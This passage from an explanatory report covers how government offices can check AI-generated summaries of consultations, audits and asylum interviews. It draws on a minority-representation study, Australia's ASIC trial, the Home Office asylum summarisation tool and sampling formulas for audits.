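Researchers running a controlled study know that a model wrote the summaries, so they can avoid one of the Canadian audit's problems. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions, with 300 people answering each. Five questions asked for a position, for example on tariffs or compulsory vaccination, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

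Five models summarised sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion and on three other qualities. The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small judging model, which scored summaries by 18 models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To study minorities, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on AI, and defined a minority in two ways. One was to ask participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The other was to have software find opinions with unusual content, meaning those with few close neighbours among the embeddings of similar responses. The team also applied the software's definition to the original ten topics. For each definition, the bias is the average representation score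 of everyone else minus that of the minority, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta = \bar{y}_{\text{others}} - \bar{y}_{\text{minority}}$$

| Minority | Topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their view was unusual | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 |
| People who thought their view was unusual | AI in their lives | About 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual content | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Opinions with unusual content | AI in their lives | 0.04 |
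| Opinions with unusual content | Average of ten topics | 0.036 |
| Randomly chosen opinions | Average of ten topics | 0.001 |

Every model represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than the rest. Across the ten topics, every model also did worse on opinions with unusual content, by 0.031 to 0.040. The random groups were as small as the minority groups but showed almost no gap, so group size does not explain the result. The gaps are modest but not trivial, since the best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in overall score.

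The size of the gap is uncertain. The judging model's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), although the best general-purpose model's correlation was only about 0.20. The judge might also underrate unusual opinions because its training data contained few like them, and comparing random groups would not reveal this. As in the Canadian audit, there were no human-written summaries for comparison.

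The two definitions also picked out mostly different people, with less than 10 per cent overlap. Some who thought they were in a minority had written something ordinary, such as that they were unsure about tariffs. One unusual opinion came from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha, and a good summary of how AI has changed American lives can leave that out. The study shows that unusual opinions get less representation, but not how many of them deserved more.

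In a test with two of the models, the order of the opinions made no clear difference, unlike the order of speakers in parliamentary debates. Average scores improved as models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off, so giving a model all 300 will not necessarily make its summary more representative.

### Proportional or informative

Whether a summary should mention the kombucha brewer depends on what a consultation is for. On one view, a summary should be proportional, giving far more space to a point from 60 per cent of respondents than to a point from 2 per cent. Consult's evaluations lean this way, treating the relative frequency of themes as the main influence on how officials interpret a consultation. The benefits evaluation excluded any theme with less than 5 per cent of responses from its ranking check. On a question with 5,000 reviewed responses, that would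 exclude a theme raised by 249 people.

Giving each view space in proportion to the number of respondents who hold it protects the reader from the writer's preferences. A minister deciding whether to go ahead wants to know how much opposition to expect, and a brief that gives one objector as much room as 500 supporters would mislead them. A proportional summary is also easier to defend in public, because anyone with the data can repeat the count.

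People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the number of responses expressing a view does not measure public opinion. An organised campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical letters. The Department for Transport notes that a more common theme does not necessarily have more influence on a policy decision. In its guidance, the department prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages, which suggest more precision than a consultation can offer.

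On the other view, a summary should above all be informative, and include any submission that tells the department something important it did not know. One technician's report that the backup batteries have failed can matter more than 500 submissions from people who like the flood warnings. The Department for Transport built CAT with this in mind. The tool looks for the main themes and also for "golden insights", which are points that only a few people make but that are highly relevant to the policy.

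Mahajan's average coverage tends to favour summaries that give points space in proportion to how many people made them, since the quickest way to raise the score is to write sentences close to the largest groups. The score would hardly change if a summary dropped a point that two people in 2,500 had made, so an office that wants rare information needs a different check.

A brief can describe how opinion divides and then list new points separately, with the number of people who made each one. If there is room for only one of these, the choice should depend on what the minister has to decide. For example, a minister needs the proportions to judge whether people will accept the flood-warning scheme, but needs the technician's point to judge whether it will work.

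### Checking proportions

Suppose 2,000 people respond to a consultation on extending the flood-warning scheme to the whole country. The auditor first removes duplicates, counts campaign letters separately and adds back responses from anyone who opted out of AI processing. A campaign should still appear in the brief, for example as "400 people sent the same letter".

Two officials then mark the themes in a random sample of 200 responses, separately and without seeing the tool's choices. They compare their results, settle the differences and work out the share of responses that raise each theme. The margin of error for a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ is roughly

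$$\pm\, 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This margin applies to the 2,000 people who responded, not to the public. The auditor sets the shares beside the space and wording in the brief:

| Theme | Share of responses | In the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the scheme extended | 62%, ± 7 points | First sentence, "widespread support" |
| Complains about false alarms | 25%, ± 6 points | Half of the last sentence, "some concerns" |
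| Worries about the cost | 8%, ± 4 points | Two full sentences |

The brief gives false alarms too little prominence. About three times as many people raised them as raised cost, yet they get a quarter of the space and vaguer wording. The sample is large enough to show this mismatch but too small to show whether a theme with 25 per cent is more common than one with 20. The auditor should therefore object to large mismatches and ignore small ones.

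The officials can use the same sample to test the tool. If the tool's counts for these 200 responses differ widely from the officials' counts on one theme, the officials should reword that theme and run the tool again. In the Scottish evaluation, most of the corrections involved a few themes, so fixing two or three definitions may be enough. The officials should also read everything that the tool marked as "Other" or left without a theme, because Consult used a label for "no reason given" 50% more often than the reviewers did. In about a third of the cases where the reviewers added "Other", they were replacing that label.

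### Searching for rare information

A random sample is a poor way to find rare points. If $k$ of $N$ respondents make a point and the auditor reads $n$ responses at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

An auditor who reads 200 of 2,000 responses is almost certain to see a theme that 100 people raised, but has only a 19 per cent chance of seeing one that two people raised. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to read about 1,550 responses. The Department for Transport's guidance on sample size is likewise designed to catch main themes that are missing from a summary.

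The gap matters more as officials read fewer of the responses. A UK government press release announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response, and the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives 2027 as the date for a wider roll-out. DSIT's record mentions unresolved legal concerns about whether such a process meets the need to read and consider every response.

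The search for rare information therefore has to cover every response. Before the search starts, someone who understands the decision lists the kinds of information that could change it. For the flood-warning scheme, these might be equipment faults, groups that warnings do not reach, legal obstacles and harm from false alarms. A model then checks the responses one at a time for each kind of information and quotes the words it relies on. It should also flag any specific fact or consequence that fits none of the categories, since the most valuable submission may be about something nobody expected.

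People can read the most promising submissions in full. The Scottish consultation had only 132 responses from organisations, which one official could read in a few days, and organisations often have technical or legal knowledge. The auditor can add the responses with the lowest coverage scores, which are the furthest from anything already in the summary. These readings also test the model. If a person finds an important fact that the model did not flag, the auditor should revise the instructions and repeat the search.

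The published results for CAT do not show how well a tool can do this. In live use, the officials' final list had 749 golden insights, 90 per cent of which CAT had found before they made changes. But the officials had worked from CAT's list and read only a random sample of responses, so they would probably have missed most of the rare points that CAT missed. A list of 749 is also far too long for a brief, and somebody still has to weight each point, just as with a finding list.

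The share of responses that people read should depend on the subject. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* collected the views of 144 people on Consult, and 85 per cent chose human oversight as a necessary safeguard. Participants wanted people to check a larger share of responses on sensitive and local issues, so that the tool did not miss critical information. Rare points matter on local issues because only a handful of people may live beside the river or use the road in question.

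A rare claim also needs checking before it goes into the brief, since one person can be mistaken. If two technicians write that nobody has tested the backup power at some stations, an official can ask the agency for its test records. The brief should then give the claim, its source and the result of the check: "Two of the 2,000 respondents, both station technicians, report untested backup power; the agency has no test records for 9 of its 30 stations." The minister can then see that very few people raised the point and that it is probably true.

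## Organising the checks in a working office

Once an office knows how to check a brief, it has to decide how many to check, who should check them and when. Two public bodies have faced these questions with real documents. Australia's corporate regulator ran a short trial in 2024 but never used the tool in its regular work. The UK Home Office ran a pilot the same year and later gave its tool to every asylum caseworker.

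### The Australian trial

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) hired Amazon Web Services to run the trial between 15 January and 16 February 2024, according to ASIC's description, quoted by interest.co.nz. After trying several models, the team chose Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, with instructions to focus on matters such as mentions of ASIC and recommendations. People summarised the same submissions, and five reviewers scored both sets without being told that a model had written some of them, though three said they had guessed.

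The human summaries scored 81 per cent and the model's 47 per cent, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. People did better on every criterion, especially at finding references to ASIC documents in a long submission. Reviewers said the model missed emphasis and nuance, left out relevant points and dwelt on minor ones. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, called the model's summaries "bland", according to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*.

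These scores don't describe current models. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and could process only about 4,000 tokens at once, too few for a long submission. The team also had little time to improve its set-up. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, AWS warned that other models might perform differently and said that promising ones had appeared during the trial. The gap between human and AI summaries has probably narrowed since, but it may not have closed. In the study by Liu and colleagues, raters still preferred human summaries to those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

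The reviewers felt that AI summaries might create extra work, because someone would have to check the facts and go back to the original submissions. This complaint is less dated than the trial's scores. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but an office that can't tell which summaries contain them still has to check just as many briefs. ASIC avoided the problem because it did not use the trial's output in its regulatory work (Riotact, 2024).

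### The Home Office pilot

People who claim asylum in the UK explain their case in an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) uses a language model to summarise these transcripts for caseworkers. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week tests in 2024, in two decision-making units. In the first test, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not; in the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Across both tests, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

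Caseworkers with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The caseworkers reported their own times. The Home Office chose the two units because they were available, so other units might save more or less.

After the first test, 26 caseworkers answered a survey. Of these, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

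Technical specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This protected the claimants, but it means the pilot tested the tool and the specialists together. Without the screening, caseworkers would also see the rejected summaries, which are the ones most likely to mislead them. The 23 minutes also exclude the specialists' time.

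The Home Office concluded that the tool had no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers had scored a sample of decisions in Calibre, the department's quality system, and a similar share held up in both groups. The published evaluation doesn't give the size of the sample. Suppose the reviewers had scored every logged case and half the decisions were satisfactory. Even then, chance alone could produce a gap between the groups of up to

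$$1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5\left(\frac{1}{334}+\frac{1}{95}\right)} \approx 11 \text{ percentage points}$$

A tool that spoiled five decisions in every hundred could easily go unnoticed in such a comparison.

Half is a realistic figure. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026) reports that 51 per cent of sampled decisions in the core units were satisfactory in the year to March 2025, which includes the ACS pilot. The scores are somewhat unreliable. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated a satisfactory rate of 54 per cent from the Calibre records, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62 per cent, and nobody could reconcile the two.

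### After the rollout

ACS went into general use on 27 April 2026. An MP had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. In a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the minister, Alex Norris, replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. His answer doesn't mention anyone screening the summaries before use, which the specialists did in the pilot.

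The main source on what happened next is the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. Its October 2026 paper, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, draws on ministers' answers and letters and on replies to freedom of information requests. According to the paper's summary, the department's experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July and found a higher error rate than in the pilot.

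Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an account of the full report, gives the numbers behind this. The experts checked 203 summaries, and 22 per cent failed. Summaries that fail or that an expert flags go to a second stage, where the experts examined 56 and 30 failed. Illingworth's (2026) *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, which links to the replies, gives 139 passes and 45 failures, leaving 19 summaries without a stated result. If all 45 failures went to the second stage, the other 11 summaries examined there were probably flagged ones from among those 19.

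The Open Rights Group compares both stages with the pilot's 9 per cent, but the Home Office didn't mark the summaries in the same way each time.

| | Pilot, 2024 | After rollout, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Found unfit | 9% | 22% at the first stage, 15% at the second |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a score of 2 or below for consistency |
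| An important fact left out | Grounds for removal | Scored under "relevance", but not in itself a fail |

The 15 per cent is the 30 second-stage failures divided by all 203 summaries. Illingworth quotes the grounds for rejection after rollout from a Home Office reply of September 2026. Under those grounds, a summary could leave out the central event of a claim and still pass if the rest was consistent and the expert found it useful. The same summary should have failed in the pilot. But the newer grounds could also reject an accurate summary that was too muddled to be useful, so the two rates don't establish whether the tool got worse. By the department's own standard, between one in seven and one in four or five of the sampled summaries were unfit for use.

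The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and that the department monitors their performance and will publish updated evaluations. The borders inspector had asked the Open Rights Group for information about the tools but would not confirm whether an inspection was under consideration.

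This defence depends on caseworkers reading the transcript as carefully as they would without a summary. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes came out of the time spent reviewing transcripts, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything, and caseworkers in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. But readers who have been told what to look for can more easily skim past what the summary left out.

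The working conditions don't encourage slow reading. In Tuckett's survey of 252 caseworkers, carried out before ACS was in general use, 84 per cent said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output and 2 per cent said quality. (The rest said both or were undecided.)

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the tool had written only 3,000 summaries in that time and 15 per cent were unfit, there would have been 450 to report. An inbox is worth having, but a low number of reports is not evidence that the summaries are good.

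### What a sample can show

The 203 checks give a fairly good estimate of the failure rate, if the experts picked the summaries at random. For a failure rate $\hat{p}$ in a sample of $n$, Wilson's formula, a refinement of the usual margin of error, gives a 95 per cent interval of

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. For 45 failures in 203, the interval runs from about 17 to 28 per cent. For the 30 failures at the second stage, it runs from about 11 to 20 per cent.

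The figure of 0.3 per cent is less reliable. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, so the figure is 203 divided by roughly 70,000, which is four months at an average of 17,515 cases a month. The true number may well be lower. Only about 58,500 people were waiting for an initial decision in October 2025, according to Tuckett, and a monthly caseload can count the same case several times.

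The share of summaries that experts check hardly affects how precisely an office can estimate the failure rate. A random sample of 203 gives almost the same interval whether the tool wrote 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But experts can stop only the faulty summaries they read. If they read 0.3 per cent, about 997 of every 1,000 faulty summaries reach caseworkers unchecked. An office can therefore use sampling to decide whether to trust a tool, but sampling does very little for people whose cases fall outside the sample.

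A briefing office usually has far fewer documents, so its difficulty is to check enough of them to see any failures at all. If a share $p$ of briefs is faulty, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random checks is $1-(1-p)^n$. To make that chance at least 95 per cent, the office needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of briefs that are faulty | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
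| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

An office that checks 59 briefs and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent are faulty, but not that none are. At two checks a month, it would take almost two and a half years to reach 59, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. The office would do better to carry out most of the checks in one go before relying on a tool, or to pool results with other offices that use the same model and similar prompts.

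The table's figures also depend on the checker noticing every fault. Without a finding list, a checker might catch only 30 per cent of the faulty briefs, about the rate at which doctors caught omissions in AI-drafted messages. A true rate of 5 per cent would then look like 1.5 per cent, and the office would need 199 checks instead of 59. The office may therefore learn more from a small sample checked against a finding list than from a large one that someone only reads through.

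### Failures that cluster

Suppose an office produces 1,000 briefs a year, 50 of them on hearings, and the tool leaves out an important witness in 20 of those 50. A random sample of 59 briefs has about a 30 per cent chance of missing all 20. If it includes one, that brief will probably look like an isolated mistake, because the sample will contain only about three briefs on hearings.

The solution is to sample each kind of document separately. Ten of the 50 hearing briefs would almost certainly include a faulty one, since the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.3 per cent. To estimate the failure rate for the whole office, the auditor then has to weight each group by its real size:

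$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of all briefs in group $h$, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the failure rate in the sample from that group. If four of the ten hearing briefs sampled are faulty and none of the 49 others are, the raw rate is 4 out of 59, or 7 per cent. Hearing briefs make up 5 per cent of all briefs, so the weighted rate is 5 per cent of 40 per cent, or 2 per cent. The manager needs both the 2 per cent overall rate and the 40 per cent rate for hearing briefs, because a low overall rate doesn't justify letting hearing briefs go out unchecked.

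A useful group contains documents whose summaries are likely to fail for the same reason, such as long transcripts, translated documents, reports with a minority opinion, or audits whose worst findings sit in an annex. Sometimes the groups that matter are groups of people. In the Home Office pilot, outcomes for the most common nationality didn't differ significantly between caseworkers with and without the tool, but there were too few cases to test other characteristics fully. If 2 per cent of claimants speak a particular language, a random sample of 203 summaries will include about four from that group.

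### Checking each summary when someone uses it

An article in ETHOS, published by Singapore's Civil Service College, makes a broader argument against relying on tests done in advance. It says an agency should worry if a model does badly on such a test, but a good result doesn't justify confidence once the tool is in use, because nobody can list beforehand all the kinds of documents officials will give it or all the purposes the summaries will serve. An official's needs may also change as they learn more about the subject. The article therefore recommends that users check each summary when they rely on it, with tools that make this quick.

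ETHOS allows an exception for very specific uses. Summaries of highly procedural court proceedings, for example, might become trustworthy after enough testing and redesign. The results after rollout show that the Home Office is still far from that point with asylum interviews, even though they all serve the same kind of decision. Policy briefs vary much more than asylum interviews do.

An office can follow the advice literally, checking every brief, and still reserve full audits for decisions where a mistake would be serious, as long as the routine check is small. The model ETHOS gives is a spellchecker, which underlines a doubtful word and leaves the choice to the writer. A similar check would add a few minutes to each brief.

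### Before the model starts

The adviser who will use the brief first writes down the decision, the reader and what might change the reader's mind. For the flood-warning scheme, this could be: "The minister will decide whether to extend the scheme to the whole country. They would hesitate if warnings miss vulnerable households or if equipment might fail in a storm." The adviser should do this before anyone sees a summary, for the same reason that the finding list comes first.

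The analyst should include this statement in the prompt, along with the word limit. A general request for accuracy does not replace it and can have the opposite effect. For a hearing with many speakers, the analyst should also have the model summarise each speech separately, then merge the summaries by theme.

The analyst has to choose whether to put the finding list in the prompt as well. A model given the list will probably cover more of it, which helps if the office only wants a good brief. But the office then can't use that list to learn what the model selects by itself. To test a tool, the analyst should put the decision and the priorities in the prompt and leave out the list.

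### Page references and what the model dropped

Every sentence in the brief that reports a finding should cite the page the finding came from, so that the checker can compare the wording without searching 300 pages for a figure. A model can give a wrong page number, so the checker has to open each cited page, not merely confirm that a number is there. The analyst can move the references to the margin in the minister's copy.

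References lead only to findings that are in the brief, but they also show which parts of the source the brief doesn't cite. Suppose the audit report on the flood-warning scheme has 60 pages, and the brief cites pages 6 to 24 and page 52. The checker looks up the uncited pages in the table of contents and sees a chapter on station equipment that starts on page 38. The checker would find the untested backup power within ten minutes of reading that chapter. This method doesn't rely on the model to identify what matters, but it can miss an omitted finding if the brief cites the same page for a different one.

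The analyst should also have the model go through the source chapter by chapter and list what it dropped, with page numbers. ETHOS suggests summarising the omitted material, but warns that the system may be confidently wrong about what it left out. The checker can therefore use the list for leads, but can't assume that a finding missing from the list is in the brief.

For a long source, even an accurate list of omissions may be too long to use. ETHOS proposes grouping the omitted material so that a person can skim it. With public comments, an official might skip a group of greetings but notice a group about caretakers' problems, which the model left out because the comments were too scattered to summarise. The official could also ask for everything omitted that refers to one part of a regulation. An office that buys a summarising tool can require such a display in the contract.

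The final brief should include a short version of this list, so that a minister who cares about an omitted topic knows to ask about it. This can take fewer than 20 words, as in "This brief does not cover staff training, procurement or the comparison with other regions (pages 25 to 37)."

### Who signs

Somebody who has read the source should sign the brief to confirm that its statements are correct, that its wording doesn't mislead, and that it includes every finding they think could change the decision. Somebody checking only for accuracy would have approved the brief that omitted the backup power.

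At the Home Office, it's unclear who confirms that each summary is accurate. The caseworker is responsible for the decision, and the experts look at a small sample of summaries. According to Illingworth, the regular quality checks cover interviews and decisions, including whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but not the summary itself. Claimants might notice an omission faster than anyone, but although they can correct the record of their interview, they never see the summary. A legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group warns that denying them the chance to correct the summary may breach data protection law.

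A briefing office can often show the draft to the people whose work it summarises. An analyst could send the flood-warning brief to the audit office and ask which missing finding would worry it most. Authors have an interest in their own work and may ask for more space than it deserves, so the analyst should recheck the source before acting on the reply. If the advice is confidential, the analyst can ask without sending the brief.

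The person who signs needs enough time to read and the authority to hold the brief back. Otherwise the signature becomes a formality, as does a rule that caseworkers must read everything when their unit rewards them for speed. If nobody has read the whole source, the brief should include a note such as "Checked against chapters 2 to 5; nobody in this office has read the annexes." The minister can then judge whether that is enough for the decision at hand.

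### What to keep

Months later, someone may ask why the minister never heard about the backup power. The office can answer only if it kept the right records. For the flood-warning brief, these would be:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The adviser's statement of the decision and priorities, dated before the first draft |
| Source | The exact file the model received, with its version and page count |
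| Model | Name, version, settings and date of the run |
| Prompt | Full text, including any standing instructions in the tool |
| Drafts | The model's first draft, unedited, and every later version |
| Check | The finding list with its weights and marks, and the passages that changed |
| Sign-off | Who read what, who signed, and what nobody checked |

The unedited first draft is the easiest of these to lose. Without it, nobody can tell whether the model left out the backup power or an adviser cut it to save space. Mahajan's audit of Canada's consultation ran into the same problem.

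If the office records the model version and prompt used for each summary, it can repeat the summary after an update and see whether the emphasis has changed. It can also find other briefs that may have the same fault. For example, if a prompt turns out to drop caveats, the office can pull every brief that used it instead of rechecking a whole year's work.

Outsiders may need the records too. The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt for ACS, according to the Open Rights Group, and has not entered the tool in the government's public register of algorithms. Illingworth reports that the department told questioners it was completing such entries retrospectively. A department may have security reasons to withhold some details, but an independent auditor can't judge the tool's instructions without seeing them.

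Records will be incomplete if staff use tools that the office hasn't approved. In Tuckett's survey, 38 of the 252 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones, and inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. An office should ask staff directly whether they used a model for a brief, and make it easy to say yes, because under a ban they may keep using the tools and leave the field for the model's name blank.

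### How much of the saved time the checks use up

The Home Office figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a full check of a summary takes a second person 72 minutes, as long as a caseworker needs to review a transcript without help. If the office checks a share $q$ of its summaries in this way, the net saving per case is

$$23 - 72q \text{ minutes}$$

Checking one summary in ten leaves about 16 of the 23 minutes saved per case. Checking 32 per cent of them uses up the whole saving, and fully checking every summary would take 49 minutes more per case than not using the tool. The specialists in the pilot may have worked faster than this, but the evaluation doesn't report their time.

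It is also uncertain whether the 23-minute saving continued after the rollout. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the Open Rights Group found that average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Staffing and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed anyone down, but they also give ministers no evidence that the system is faster.

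The calculation is different for a brief, because the model mainly replaces writing. If a person needs three to four hours to write one, as in CJR's test, having a model write it and spending two hours checking it would still save one or two hours. If an analyst has to read a 300-page inquiry before signing, the reading will take most of the time whether a person or a model writes the brief, and the office saves only the drafting time.

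The cheapest checker is therefore someone who has to read the source anyway. A policy official preparing advice on the inquiry already knows the source well and could mark a brief against the finding list in perhaps half an hour. Giving the job to a separate quality team would mean paying a second person to read all 300 pages.
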